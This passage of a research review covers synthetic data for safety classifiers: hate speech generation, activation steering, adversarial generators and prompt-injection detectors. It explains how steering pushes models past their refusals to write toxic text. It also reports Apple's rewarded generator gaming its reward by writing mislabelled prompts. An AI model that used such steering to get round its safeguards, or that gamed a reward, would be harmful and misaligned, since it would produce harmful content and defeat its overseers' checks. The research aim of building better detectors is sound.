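Subjectivity probably isn't the whole explanation. The crowd workers agreed about humour hardly more than chance would predict, yet a classifier trained on real text scored 97.0. Since the workers had no shared sense of humour for it to learn, the classifier more likely learned some regular difference between the texts labelled humorous and the others, such as their style or origin. GPT-3.5 couldn't reproduce such a difference from instructions, but it could copy it from examples, which would explain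 why few-shot prompting recovered 31 of the 41 points. Part of the apparent effect of subjectivity may therefore arise because the real training text shares a source with the test data, as the real WhatsApp messages did.

A second result is less open to this objection because it compares texts within one task. In eight of the ten tasks, classifiers trained on zero-shot text were clearly more accurate on texts whose labels people agreed on. Classifiers trained on real text showed the same tendency, but usually more weakly. For bullying, this suggests that synthetic training data would reduce accuracy most on teasing, quotation and in-jokes, and least on open threats. Irony remains an exception, since classifiers trained on few-shot text scored 9 points higher than those trained on real text. Li and colleagues suggest that language models are good at the creative writing that ironic tweets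 require.

### Replacing real hate speech

None of Li's ten tasks was hate speech detection. In *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024) ran the replacement test on six datasets of posts labeled for hate or other toxicity. For each dataset, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 Curie on the toxic posts and another on the non-toxic ones, and had each write about 40,000 new posts. They then used a classifier trained on the original posts to remove texts that did not seem to fit their label. On one dataset of hateful tweets, it rejected 96% of the texts meant to be toxic, leaving about 1,500. The researchers attribute this to the generator's built-in limits on harmful output.

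On that dataset, macro-F1 fell from 92.4 with the original posts to 45.7 with synthetic ones. Training on synthetic posts gave significantly worse results on three of the six datasets in at least one of two versions of the test, and no significant difference on the others. The lack of a difference is weak evidence that the synthetic posts were good enough, because scores varied widely between runs and the test posts came from the same data that had trained both the generator and the filter, which could inflate the synthetic scores. The researchers also report some overlap between training and test data in two of the datasets.

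Rewriting real posts gives better results than inventing new ones. In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024) had a model rephrase each post in existing English datasets of abusive language. Classifiers trained on the rewritten posts performed as well as those trained on the originals, and sometimes better. They also seemed to perform better on posts from other datasets. A rewritten post keeps the original's target and point, which a generator working from instructions would have to invent. Nobody could trace the rewritten posts back to the originals online, so the method could let researchers share rewritten versions of data they aren't allowed to publish. It doesn't help a team that has no real posts.

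Average scores can also hide losses for particular groups. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, added about 30,000 synthetic posts to 1,000 real ones, focusing on hatred that existing datasets rarely cover, such as ableism and ageism. The effect varied greatly between target groups, and simpler ways of varying the real posts sometimes helped more than a language model did.

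A generator that no longer refuses to write toxic text can still produce too little variety. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, altered the internal activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models so that they would write toxic text. The models did so, but they repeated a small set of insults. Systems trained on this output to rewrite toxic sentences politely scored up to 30% lower than systems trained on human text. That figure does not apply to classifiers, but a classifier trained on the same few insults would have little chance to learn others.

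A small amount of real text may recover much of the loss. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) kept the training set the same size while replacing human examples with synthetic ones step by step. On almost all datasets, performance declined only slightly until 90% of the data was synthetic, then dropped sharply. Adding 125 human examples to a synthetic set of 5,000 reliably improved performance. The tasks were fact-checking and question answering, where people disagree less than they do about bullying. The first version of *Synthetic vs. Gold* (2025) reported that combining real and synthetic messages worked better than using real messages alone, but the final version leaves such mixtures to future work.

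## Steered and prompted examples compared: success, coherence and diversity

A model trained to be safe seldom writes the violations that a classifier has to learn, and GPT-4o's tame bullies are one example. *ToxiLab* (2024) asked six open models to write hate speech and texts about political figures. One LLaMA model produced valid political texts at least 85% of the time but valid hate speech at most 10% of the time, and Gemma refused to write hate speech. Mistral and Vicuna produced valid hate speech at least 85% of the time, though their texts were often repetitive.

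Even when a model does not refuse to write toxic text, the text may do little to improve a classifier. In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) kept half of the labelled training data from four hate speech datasets and replaced the rest with synthetic toxic text. Without any replacement, a BERT classifier had an average F1 of 44.0 on the hateful classes. Adding GPT-4o's text gave 43.9, and adding real posts translated into German and back gave 45.6. Restoring the missing real posts raised the score only to 46.4, so the differences are small, but GPT-4o's text brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that safety training had made its text too mild.

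A company that trains its own models can use a version that never learned to refuse, as Anthropic does. Activation steering is an alternative for anyone with access to a model's internals.

### How steering works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state, or activations. Researchers record these numbers for violating examples and for compliant ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector:

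v = (average h on violating examples) − (average h on compliant examples)

They then give the model an ordinary prompt and change its hidden state at every step of its answer:

h → h + λv

λ sets the steering strength. At zero the model answers normally, and a larger λ should push the answer further towards a violation. The prompt contains no improper request, so the model has nothing to refuse.

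*AxBench* (2025) found that steering was much worse than prompting at making a model express a requested concept. A newer steering method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) has since outperformed prompting on two parts of that benchmark. Both papers evaluate the generated text rather than classifiers trained on it, and the text that scores best may not be the best training data.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, trained classifiers on steered text for four concepts: toxicity, hallucination (false statements), sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts) and unfaithfulness (claims that the supplied document does not support). For each concept, they computed the steering vector in four ways from 128 pairs of violating and compliant examples. The first was the subtraction above, and the second scaled the result to length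 1, so that λ alone set the strength. The other two, logistic regression and recursive feature machines, fitted a small model to distinguish violating from compliant hidden states and used the direction it relied on.

Two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, generated the examples. The smaller model balanced violation, coherence and variety significantly better in 8 of 16 comparisons, and the larger model did in 2, so the classifier tests used only the smaller model's text.

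Each classifier was a copy of Mistral-7B, fine-tuned to detect one concept, such as sycophancy, in a response. To train classifiers on steered data, the team kept the original compliant examples and replaced all the violating ones with steered answers. For comparison, they trained two more classifiers per concept, one on the original violating examples and one on prompted examples. They had refined the prompts over four to six rounds, and the final versions told the model that its output would improve detection systems.

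### Steering against prompting

The 112 main runs covered every combination of four concepts, four vectors and seven strengths from 0.4 to 1.0. The table shows AUC (AUROC in the paper) on original test examples.

| Concept | Original examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
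| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The best steered set beat prompting on three of the four concepts, but only 29 of the 112 steered runs beat prompting. The paper's abstract gives 41 of 136 because it includes an added test of steering at a single layer, in which 12 of 24 runs beat prompting. That test used only the scaled vector and covered only unfaithfulness, the concept on which steering does best. Steering at one layer was less reliable than adding the same kind of vector at every layer, which beat prompting in all seven runs.

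Steering's three wins over prompting are not equally convincing. For unfaithfulness, steering closed about half of the gap between prompted and original examples, and most settings helped. The hallucination win is negligible. The published scores for hallucination and sycophancy are consistent with a test set of 50 violating and 50 compliant answers, or 2,500 possible pairs. If so, the best steered classifier for hallucination ranked only five more pairs correctly than the prompted one. A developer choosing by validation score would have picked a different setting, which scored 0.988 on the test, slightly below prompting.

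For sycophancy, the gain of 0.04 in AUC is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.05 for an AUC near 0.78 on such a small test. The gain is also the best of 28 attempts, measured against a single prompted run.

Steering did worse than prompting in every comparison on toxicity, the concept closest to what content policies usually forbid. Raising λ barely made the steered answers more toxic, so many of them were probably harmless texts labelled as violations. Prompting did fairly well, which suggests that OLMo did not refuse very often when told that its output would be used for detection. Steering may be more useful with a generator that refuses more, but the experiment did not include one.

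The comparison also gave steering an advantage. The team computed the vectors using 128 real violating examples per concept and used another 100 for tuning, while the prompts defined the violation but gave no examples. Few-shot prompting with some of the same examples would have been a fairer comparison, since it recovered most of the loss on humour in the previous section. The team did not test it, nor did they train a classifier on the 228 real violating examples alone. A developer with no real violations cannot compute the vector this way.

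### Why stronger steering can train a worse classifier

Deshpande and colleagues measured success by having Claude Haiku 4.5 rate from 1 to 5 how clearly each answer showed the intended violation. They measured coherence with a reward model trained to score the quality of answers. As λ rose, success generally rose and coherence fell. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a model steered to ask particular types of question.

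The team measured variety within an answer using MTLD, which reflects how long a text goes on before it starts repeating its vocabulary. They measured variety across a whole set by how far a compression program could shrink the text, because repeated phrases compress well. They also counted distinct short word sequences.

Variety within individual answers often persisted, and for unfaithfulness and toxicity it hardly changed with λ. Variety across the set, measured by compression, fell as λ increased in seven of the eight combinations of concept and generator, with correlations as low as −0.93, but rose for sycophancy on the smaller model. A developer who read the answers one at a time could easily miss this loss, just as the experts who rated Llama's chats one by one missed what the set lacked. One likely cause is that steering pushes every answer in the same direction, whatever the prompt.

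A narrow set of examples, like the repeated insults in the previous section, leaves the classifier unprepared for other violations. If the examples are incoherent, the classifier can learn to treat garbled writing as the sign of a violation, which is useless when real violations are fluent. With the unscaled vector for hallucination, AUC fell from 0.988 at λ = 0.4 to 0.645 at λ = 1.0. The classifier at λ = 1.0 had an F1 of 0.66, about the same as flagging everything in a balanced test.

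The success score may favor the wrong examples. In the original unfaithfulness data, one unsupported phrase in an otherwise accurate answer counts as a violation, but the judge gave its top score to answers with major contradictions or substantial invention. Strong steering is meant to produce such flagrant cases, and a classifier trained on them can miss a single wrong detail.

Very weak steering also fails, because it leaves compliant answers labeled as violating. For unfaithfulness, an intermediate strength worked best. With the scaled vector, AUC was 0.679 at λ = 0.4, 0.697 at λ = 0.7 and 0.643 at λ = 1.0.

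### Choosing a setting before training

Training a classifier for every setting is expensive, so the team looked for measurements of the generated text that would predict the result. They recommend the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = 3 / (1/success + 1/coherence + 1/diversity)

The harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity is low if any one of them is low. A set that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three measures, in that order, has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

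The next table shows how several measurements correlated with the classifier's AUC over 28 runs per concept. The last two rows are harmonic means, and the last row uses the diversity measure based on word sequences.

| Measurement | Unfaithfulness | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.57 | −0.41 | −0.77 | −0.79 |
| Coherence | +0.60 | −0.69 | +0.81 | +0.88 |
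| Success and coherence | −0.05 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.08 |
| Success, coherence and diversity | +0.27 | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

More successful steering went with worse classifiers on all four concepts, at least at strengths of 0.4 and above. Coherence was the best single predictor of classifier performance on three concepts, but on sycophancy, less coherent sets produced better classifiers. The three-part score correlated positively with AUC on all four concepts, but it predicts AUC only weakly, since a correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation and one of 0.27 for about 7%.

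The evidence for diversity is weaker than the paper's emphasis suggests. Deshpande and colleagues do not report how diversity alone correlates with AUC, and adding it to success and coherence changed the correlation for hallucination by only 0.02. In the single-layer test, the three-part score correlated with AUC at between 0.62 and 0.65, but they do not report the correlation without diversity. The 28 runs per concept are also less informative than 28 independent experiments, because they use the same four vectors at seven strengths, and all the text came from one OLMo model.

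Measures of variety can also miss repetition. Pletenev and colleagues, whose altered models overused a few insults, found nearly as many different insults in one Qwen model's text as in the human text (367 versus 390). But the Qwen model used its most common swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared about 6,000 times. Word counts also treat two paraphrases of the same insult as variety. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) instead proposes a score that converts each text into a numerical representation, compares every pair and summarises the similarities.

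More varied training data does not always produce a better classifier. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), filtering out similar examples shrank the training set, and the classifier improved only where enough examples remained.

### Steering that increases variety

Steering can make a generated set more varied. Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, generated data for sentiment and topic classifiers in 11 languages, using four Llama and Gemma models. One of their steering vectors was the difference between human-written sentences and the same sentences after machine translation into another language and back. Adding it in the early layers usually made the texts more varied. It also improved the classifier in 98% of language-generator combinations, by about 2 to 5 F1 points on average, depending on the generator.

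Part of that success came from using validation data to choose the best of four steering strengths for each case. With one fixed strength per generator, the share of cases that improved fell to 80%. Llama models often repeated themselves or wrote nothing at the higher strengths.

The vector's role probably explains much of the contrast with Deshpande and colleagues' results. In Cegin and colleagues' study, the prompt determined the label, such as a positive or negative review, and the vector changed only how natural the writing was, so it did not have to push every text towards the same kind of content. Steering still added about 2 to 3 points when the prompt already contained human examples, so it can complement few-shot prompting. Cegin and colleagues did not test this method on harmful text, where a generator might still refuse the prompt.

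### Adding to real data, and false alarms

Most developers in the earlier sections who had real violations would add synthetic ones to them. Deshpande and colleagues instead replaced the real ones, which shows how well steered text can substitute for missing data. They did this partly to keep the training sets small. They also explain that adding even poor steered examples to the original data leaves the classifier about as good as the original data alone, which hides the differences between settings. They give no figures for this, so it is unclear whether the best steered examples would improve a classifier already trained on real ones.

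Generated examples replaced all the violating ones, while the compliant ones still came from the original data, so the classifier could also separate the two partly by style or length. For example, the sycophancy prompts limited answers to two sentences, while steered answers could run to 256 tokens. Some of the difference between steering and prompting may reflect how closely each matched the original answers in form. Having the same generator write the compliant answers too would make authorship a less useful clue.

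The team reports AUC, F1 and AUPRC, but not recall at a fixed false-positive rate. An AUC of 0.78 doesn't determine how many violations a classifier would catch if it could flag only one compliant answer in 200. The hallucination and sycophancy tests were too small to measure this, because with 50 compliant answers, a single false positive is already a rate of 2%.

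## Small safety classifiers trained on examples aimed at their own mistakes

The generators in the previous sections had no information about which examples the classifier already got right, so some of their output probably did little to improve it. OpenAI used active learning to reduce this waste for real messages. Several teams have tried something similar with synthetic text, steering a generator towards examples that the classifier gets wrong. The label for each generated text usually comes from the instruction or example given to the generator, so an apparent classifier mistake may be a labelling error.

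### Hate speech steered by a classifier

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt. The dataset has 274,186 sentences about 13 minority groups, half meant to be hateful and half meant to be harmless. The team wanted implicit hate, and 98% of the sentences contain no slurs or swearwords. GPT-3 generated each sentence from a prompt containing five examples about the same group, either all hateful or all harmless to match the intended output.

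HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained to detect abusive language, also influenced the wording of 14,174 of the sentences. At each step, the program chose words by combining GPT-3's probabilities with HateBERT's scores. After hateful examples, it favoured wording that HateBERT scored as harmless, and after harmless examples, wording that HateBERT scored as hateful.

The team then trained HateBERT and a RoBERTa-based classifier on the new sentences. The table shows their AUC on three sets of human-written posts. The steered and plain training sets were equal in size, and the last column shows results from training on both combined.

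| Classifier and test set | Before | Steered text | Plain text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, SocialBiasFrames | .60 | .66 | .65 | .71 |
| HateBERT, ImplicitHateCorpus | .60 | .60 | .61 | .67 |
| HateBERT, DynaHate | .47 | .54 | .59 | .66 |
| RoBERTa, SocialBiasFrames | .65 | .70 | .67 | .70 |
| RoBERTa, ImplicitHateCorpus | .57 | .64 | .63 | .66 |
| RoBERTa, DynaHate | .49 | .51 | .50 | .54 |

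The combined set raised AUC in every row, by .05 to .19. The steered and plain columns have the same average, .608, so steering does not explain the gain. The combined set may have done better because it was twice as large. On *ToxiGen*'s own test sentences, HateBERT reached .96, far above its scores on human writing. The bullying classifiers showed a similar pattern, scoring well only on synthetic messages.

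The training labels came from the prompts, and Hartvigsen and colleagues checked them twice. In the smaller check, GPT-3 wrote one steered and one plain sentence for each of 125 prompts. When the prompt was hateful, annotators judged 68% of the plain sentences to be toxic but only 40% of the steered ones. HateBERT is right more often than not, so pushing a sentence towards what HateBERT considers harmless often makes it harmless. In a larger check of 8,960 training sentences, the order reversed, with 58% for plain text and 67% for steered text. The smaller check is better evidence of what steering does because the larger sample did not match sentences by prompt, but the larger check better describes the finished set.

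By either check, at least a third of the sentences labelled hateful were not clearly hateful. AUC can miss much of the effect of this label noise, because one-sided noise can raise all the scores without changing their order. The team also trained a classifier on the 8,960 human-rated sentences and released its predictions as alternative labels, but the results in the table do not use them.

### Apple's rewarded generator

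In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple changed the generator itself instead of steering its word choices. Their classifier has 300 million parameters, and a model with 7 billion did no better in their tests.

Human testers first wrote seed examples for each category of risk, including borderline cases. A language model then listed variations on each category, turned them into realistic requests and varied the style. The team also paraphrased existing prompts, and produced a million requests in all, half of them harmful.

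To clean a training set, they add a term to the classifier's training objective that separates examples into groups by loss, which measures how badly the classifier predicts a label. They then remove the highest-loss group as probable labelling errors. When the training data was public, this raised F1 on all four test sets, including from 0.492 to 0.589 on ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot.

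The search for errors is a separate stage, which in the published test started from three cleaned public datasets and not from the million requests:

1. The team trains the classifier and computes its loss on every training example. They drop the 20% with the highest loss as likely errors, and keep those of the rest whose loss is above average.
2. They fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter generator on these hard examples. It writes 10,000 new ones, harmful or harmless as instructed, and the classifier trains on them.
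3. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator to earn a higher reward. The reward is the classifier's loss on the text. The rewarded generator writes another 10,000 examples, and the classifier trains again.

Generator and classifier now have opposite aims. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, who developed a related method for a classifier called DuoGuard, write these aims as a minimax problem:

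min over C, max over G: E[−log C(*y* | *x*)] − β · KL(G ‖ G₀)

G is the generator, *x* is a text it writes, and *y* is the label assigned to that text. C(*y* | *x*) is the probability the classifier gives that label, and −log C(*y* | *x*) is the classifier's loss, which is about 0.1 when the probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. E averages the loss over the generator's texts. The classifier is trained to lower this average, and the generator is trained to raise it. KL measures how far the generator's output has moved from that of its starting version, G₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. Apple's penalty applies to movement since the previous round, so changes can add up across rounds. With less constrained forms of reinforcement learning, Apple's generator soon collapsed into repetitive nonsense.

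Nothing in the formula requires *y* to be the correct label. Apple's results suggest that this matters:

| Classifier's training data | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPRC | OpenAI 2022 F1 | HarmBench F1 | WildGuard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | .686 | .737 | .595 | .839 | .818 |
| With text from the tuned generator | .572 | .783 | .615 | .874 | .848 |
| With text from the rewarded generator | .566 | .776 | – | – | – |
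| After a second rewarded round | .470 | .694 | – | – | – |

Tuning the generator on hard examples raised F1 on three test sets by .020 to .035 and lowered it on ToxicChat by .114. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so its F1 depends on recall alone and doesn't measure false alarms. Recall there rose from about 72% to 78%. On ToxicChat, AUPRC rose while F1 fell, so the classifier probably ranked messages better but applied a threshold that no longer suited its scores. Resetting the threshold might recover the lost F1, but it would not reverse the drop in AUPRC after the second rewarded round, which left AUPRC below its starting point.

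Ilin and colleagues read the generated text and found that the rewarded generator was writing harmful prompts when told to write harmless ones, and vice versa. One supposedly harmless prompt asked for a way to manipulate people. Mislabeled prompts like this earn a high reward because a good classifier gives a low probability to a wrong label. The selection step had guarded against such errors by dropping the examples with the highest loss, but the generator earned the highest reward for examples of that kind.

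### How a search for errors collects wrong labels

The problem also arises without reinforcement learning. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 texts, 5% of them with the wrong label, and the classifier judges 90% of texts correctly. It will disagree with the labels of 950 of the 9,500 correctly labelled texts, which it misjudges, and 450 of the 500 mislabelled texts, which it judges correctly. A developer who keeps only the texts where the classifier disagrees with the label gets 1,400 texts, 32% of them mislabelled.

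If the classifier improves to 98% accuracy, the same search returns 190 real mistakes and 490 wrong labels, so 72% of the set is mislabelled. The search therefore gets less useful as the classifier gets better, even if the generator's error rate stays at 5%.

These wrong labels are also more damaging than random ones, since each contradicts a correct judgment the classifier had already made. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) tests a classifier's resistance to label noise by randomly corrupting training labels and tracking how fast F1 falls. A classifier could do well on that test and still be harmed by wrong labels concentrated on the cases it used to get right.

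Checking the labels independently helps a great deal. If a checker removed 80% of the mislabelled texts and 10% of the correctly labelled ones, the share of wrong labels would fall from 32% to about 10%, or from 72% to 36% for the better classifier. The gain may be smaller in practice, because texts that confuse the classifier may also confuse the checker. Developers can also leave out noisy adversarial data, as Anthropic has done.

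### DuoGuard's label check

Deng and colleagues built a check of this kind into DuoGuard, whose main version has 500 million parameters. They started with about two million public examples, 81% of them in English, and wanted the classifier to work in French, German and Spanish too. For each seed example, a generator without safety training wrote eight new texts in a chosen language, following instructions that depended on whether the seed was harmful. The original version of the generator then rated each text's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The team discarded texts whose rating contradicted the seed's label, and added the rest to the training data only if the classifier got them wrong.

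The same rating helps train the generator to prefer texts that the classifier misjudges and whose rating fits the label. A text that counts as misjudged only because its label is wrong can serve as an example of what to avoid. This closes the loophole that Apple's generator exploited, to the extent that the ratings are reliable. However, they come from an earlier version of the generator, which may make the same mistakes, and a middling score of 3 is enough to confirm a harmful label.

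Deng and colleagues also prove that the two models approach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing alone. The proof requires β to be more than 8, even if every other constant takes its most favourable value. The experiments used 0.01, so the guarantee does not cover them. The proof also treats the assigned label as the target, so if the generator changes a text's meaning without changing its label, the classifier can converge on the wrong answer.

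In English, DuoGuard had an average F1 of 74.9 across six test sets, against 63.4 for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. It scored higher on ToxicChat (70.1 to 54.0) and BeaverTails (86.1 to 70.1), but its seed data included the training portions of both. It scored lower on OpenAI's 2022 test set (70.8 to 79.0) and on XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution (82.3 to 88.4). These results are weak evidence about the effect of the search for errors, because the two classifiers differ in almost everything else too.

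F1 in French, German and Spanish rose substantially after the first round of generation. But 87% of that round's synthetic text was in those languages, and more text in them might have raised F1 even if it had not targeted the classifier's errors. Before any generation, adding the public French data to the English data had raised F1 on a French translation of OpenAI's test set from 51.3 to 65.2. Deng and colleagues do not report a run with the same amount of randomly chosen synthetic text.

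*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making that comparison. It adapted DuoGuard's method to Chinese and trained classifiers of three sizes. In the first round, an ordinary generator rewrote the training prompts. In the second, a generator trained on the classifier's mistakes rewrote the prompts, and its texts replaced those from the first round. The table shows F1 by classifier size.

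| Training data | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set only | 63.8 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| With ordinary rewrites | 77.4 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| With error-seeking rewrites, standard training | 72.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| With error-seeking rewrites, adjusted training | 82.7 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

"Standard" and "adjusted" describe how the generator was trained. The adjusted method varies the penalty β according to how well the generator already separates good examples from bad ones.

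Ordinary rewriting produced at least half of the total gain at every size. Targeting the classifier's errors added 3 to 4 points for the two larger classifiers under standard training, but lowered the smallest one's score by nearly 5 points. Label noise alone does not explain that drop well. The smallest classifier makes the most real mistakes, so wrong labels should make up a smaller share of the examples the search finds. Those examples may instead have been too hard or too similar for such a small model.

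These gains have not been shown on human-written prompts. Four models voted on the labels of the starting set, with a fifth to break ties, but most of the test set came from the same pipeline, which used largely model-written text. Yu and colleagues tested the finished classifiers on public datasets, but they report the effect of each round only on their own data.

### Hard cases and realistic ones

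A generator can target difficult cases without feedback from the classifier. *BARRED*, the pipeline in which a panel of models must agree on each label, prompts a model for texts close to the boundary of a rule. When Mazza and Levi fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano on this data, its accuracy on examples curated and labeled by people rose from 70% to 87% for a privacy rule and from 80% to 89% for health compliance. The fine-tuned models scored 98% and 99% on synthetic tests checked by a person, so the synthetic tests overstated their accuracy.

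Synthetic examples can also be optimised for realism. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained classifiers for two financial applications at JPMorgan Chase, one to recognise off-topic questions to a chatbot and the other to recognise prompt injection, in which a user tries to override an application's instructions. A generator writes queries that the classifier should flag. A second model receives a real query and a synthetic one, guesses which is synthetic and explains why. A third model uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, and the cycle repeats.

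The table compares this full pipeline with a single pass through the generator. Both datasets were used to train the same model, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters. GPT-5.2 received only a prompt written by another language model. All test queries were real and had human labels.

| Method | Off-topic macro-F1 | Off-topic accuracy | Injection macro-F1 | Injection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, full pipeline | .66 | 76% | .92 | 95% |
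| Gemma, single pass | .45 | 73% | .86 | 92% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | .45 | 72% | .73 | 78% |

The off-topic test had 46 off-topic queries and 154 acceptable ones, so calling every query acceptable would give 77% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about .44. The published figures imply that the full-pipeline classifier caught roughly 22 of the 46 and wrongly flagged about 24 acceptable ones. The single-pass classifier and GPT-5.2 each caught only about two. GPT-5.2's score seems more likely to reflect a poor description of the topic than an inability to recognise it. On prompt injection, GPT-5.2 caught about nine in ten attempts but flagged around a quarter of the harmless queries. A better prompt might narrow the gap on both tests, so the comparison between the two Gemma classifiers is more convincing than the comparison with GPT-5.2.

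Realism mattered especially here because, as in the steering experiments, a generator wrote the harmful training examples but not the harmless ones. A classifier trained on such data can learn to detect machine writing instead of harm, a shortcut that *HaloGuard 1.0* warns about. Making the synthetic examples harder to recognise as machine-written weakens that shortcut. Results from Apple also suggest that realism helps. When Ilin and colleagues kept only the synthetic examples most similar to real ToxicChat messages, F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77, though the filter relied on real messages from the dataset used for testing.

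Making synthetic queries more realistic can also produce wrong labels. In *Fence*, harmful content is a clue that a query is synthetic. When Lakara and colleagues let the second model's instructions evolve, it began picking out harmful queries instead of artificial ones, so they kept its instructions constant. The setup still favors tamer queries from the generator, because these look more like the real, harmless ones. No later step checks whether a query breaks the rule.

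## A health-advice classifier: making training text resemble a model's output

A classifier that checks a chatbot's answers needs training text that looks machine-written, unlike the queries in *Fence*, which had to look human-written. Most public training sets, however, consist of text by people. In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem for a classifier that detects health advice in a language model's output. Their method, backprompting, turns a human-written text into a question and has a model answer it.

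The classifier is meant to detect any explicit recommendation about what a person should do, whether good or bad. The hard part is separating advice, such as "try walking every day," from other medical text, such as "walking lowers blood pressure."

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that model-written text forms a compact cluster when converted into numerical representations, while human texts scatter widely. But a classifier trained on human text doesn't always do worse on model-written text. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate speech detectors on 7,838 human-labelled texts from six language models. TweetHate, a detector trained on tweets, had a macro-F1 of 0.742 on posts by people and scored higher on the text of five of the six models. Developers therefore have to measure the size and direction of the performance gap for each task.

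### From a research sentence to a chatbot's answer

Cheng and colleagues started from three public datasets. Two contain health advice and other health text from medical research and online health communities. The third consists of online reviews and forum posts, which served as general content. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote both the questions and the answers.

One of the original sentences states that HIV specialists in Georgia should prioritise certain interventions. It goes through four steps:

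1. Llama receives the sentence and has to supply the question that a user might have asked to get it. It asks what these specialists should prioritise.
2. Llama answers that question. The answer opens with a conference on HIV in Georgia and continues with a numbered list of priorities, starting with a stronger healthcare system.
3. A version of BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters, predicts whether the answer is health advice, other health content or general content. The team had already trained it on the three human-written datasets.
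4. A program groups answers that have the same predicted label and similar numerical representations. A person labels the answer at the centre of each group, and all the others in the group receive the same label.

The new text keeps the subject but has the length and list format of a chatbot's answer, and the original label may no longer apply. The team put 6,147 pieces of human-written advice through this process, and only 2,343 of the answers, or 38%, were labelled as advice. Copying the original labels would have wrongly marked the other 62% as advice.

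In two of the three examples that Cheng and colleagues print, the question is unrelated to the original sentence. For example, a sentence about monitoring a resistant bacterium is paired with a question about oral chemotherapy. This may be a mix-up in the table. If the data does look like this, the mismatch does little harm, because the labels depend on the answers.

The published figures imply 20 groups per dataset, or 60 human judgements for 16,072 answers. To check the labels, the team read two answers from each group and found 9 errors in 120. Eight were harmless texts labelled as advice. Five of those came from the medical research set, where only 18% of answers were labelled as advice, so a large share of those labels could be wrong.

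### What each training stage added

The final classifier is another BART model, trained in two stages. The first stage uses the two human-written health datasets and 9,925 synthetic general texts, and is meant to teach the classifier not to flag irrelevant text. The second uses only the 6,147 answers derived from human-written advice.

The main test was HeAL, a benchmark of 402 texts, 241 of which are advice. The baselines included several prompted language models, of which GPT-4o did best, and the same BART model trained in one stage. The false-positive rates below were calculated from the published precision and recall.

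| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, human text only | 81.3% | 18.6% | 86.7% | 83.9 |
| BART, synthetic text only | 76.3% | 9.3% | 92.5% | 83.6 |
| BART, both in one stage | 76.3% | 13.0% | 89.8% | 82.5 |
| BART, first stage only | 72.2% | 19.3% | 84.9% | 78.0 |
| BART, both stages | 85.1% | 14.3% | 89.9% | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93.4% | 36.0% | 79.5% | 85.9 |

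The classifier trained in two stages caught nine more pieces of advice and raised seven fewer false alarms than the one trained on human text alone. All of the gain came from the second stage, since the first stage alone did worse than ordinary training on human text. Mixing human and synthetic text in one stage did not help either, which suggests that the order matters. The differences are small, however. The two-stage classifier labelled 15 more of the 402 texts correctly than GPT-4o did, which is significant only at the 90% level. Cheng and colleagues also tried swapping the synthetic data between the stages, but the published results are identical to those of another model, Llama 3 70B. This is probably a copying error, so the effect of the swap is unknown.

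The first stage may do badly because all its model-written examples are harmless and all its examples of advice are written by people. A classifier can therefore learn to treat machine-written text as safe, which is the reverse of the shortcut that threatened *Fence*. The second stage would correct this because it contains both advice and harmless text written by the same model.

### Five thousand real items

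Cheng and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 5,000 items of internal production data. Only 8 were health advice, while 350 were other health content and the rest had nothing to do with health. They report accuracy and false-positive rates, which imply these counts:

| Training | False alarms | Advice missed (of 8) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 194 | 1 | 3% |
| Synthetic text only | 123 | 0 | 6% |
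| First stage only | 35 | 3 | 13% |
| Both stages | 143 | 0 | 5% |

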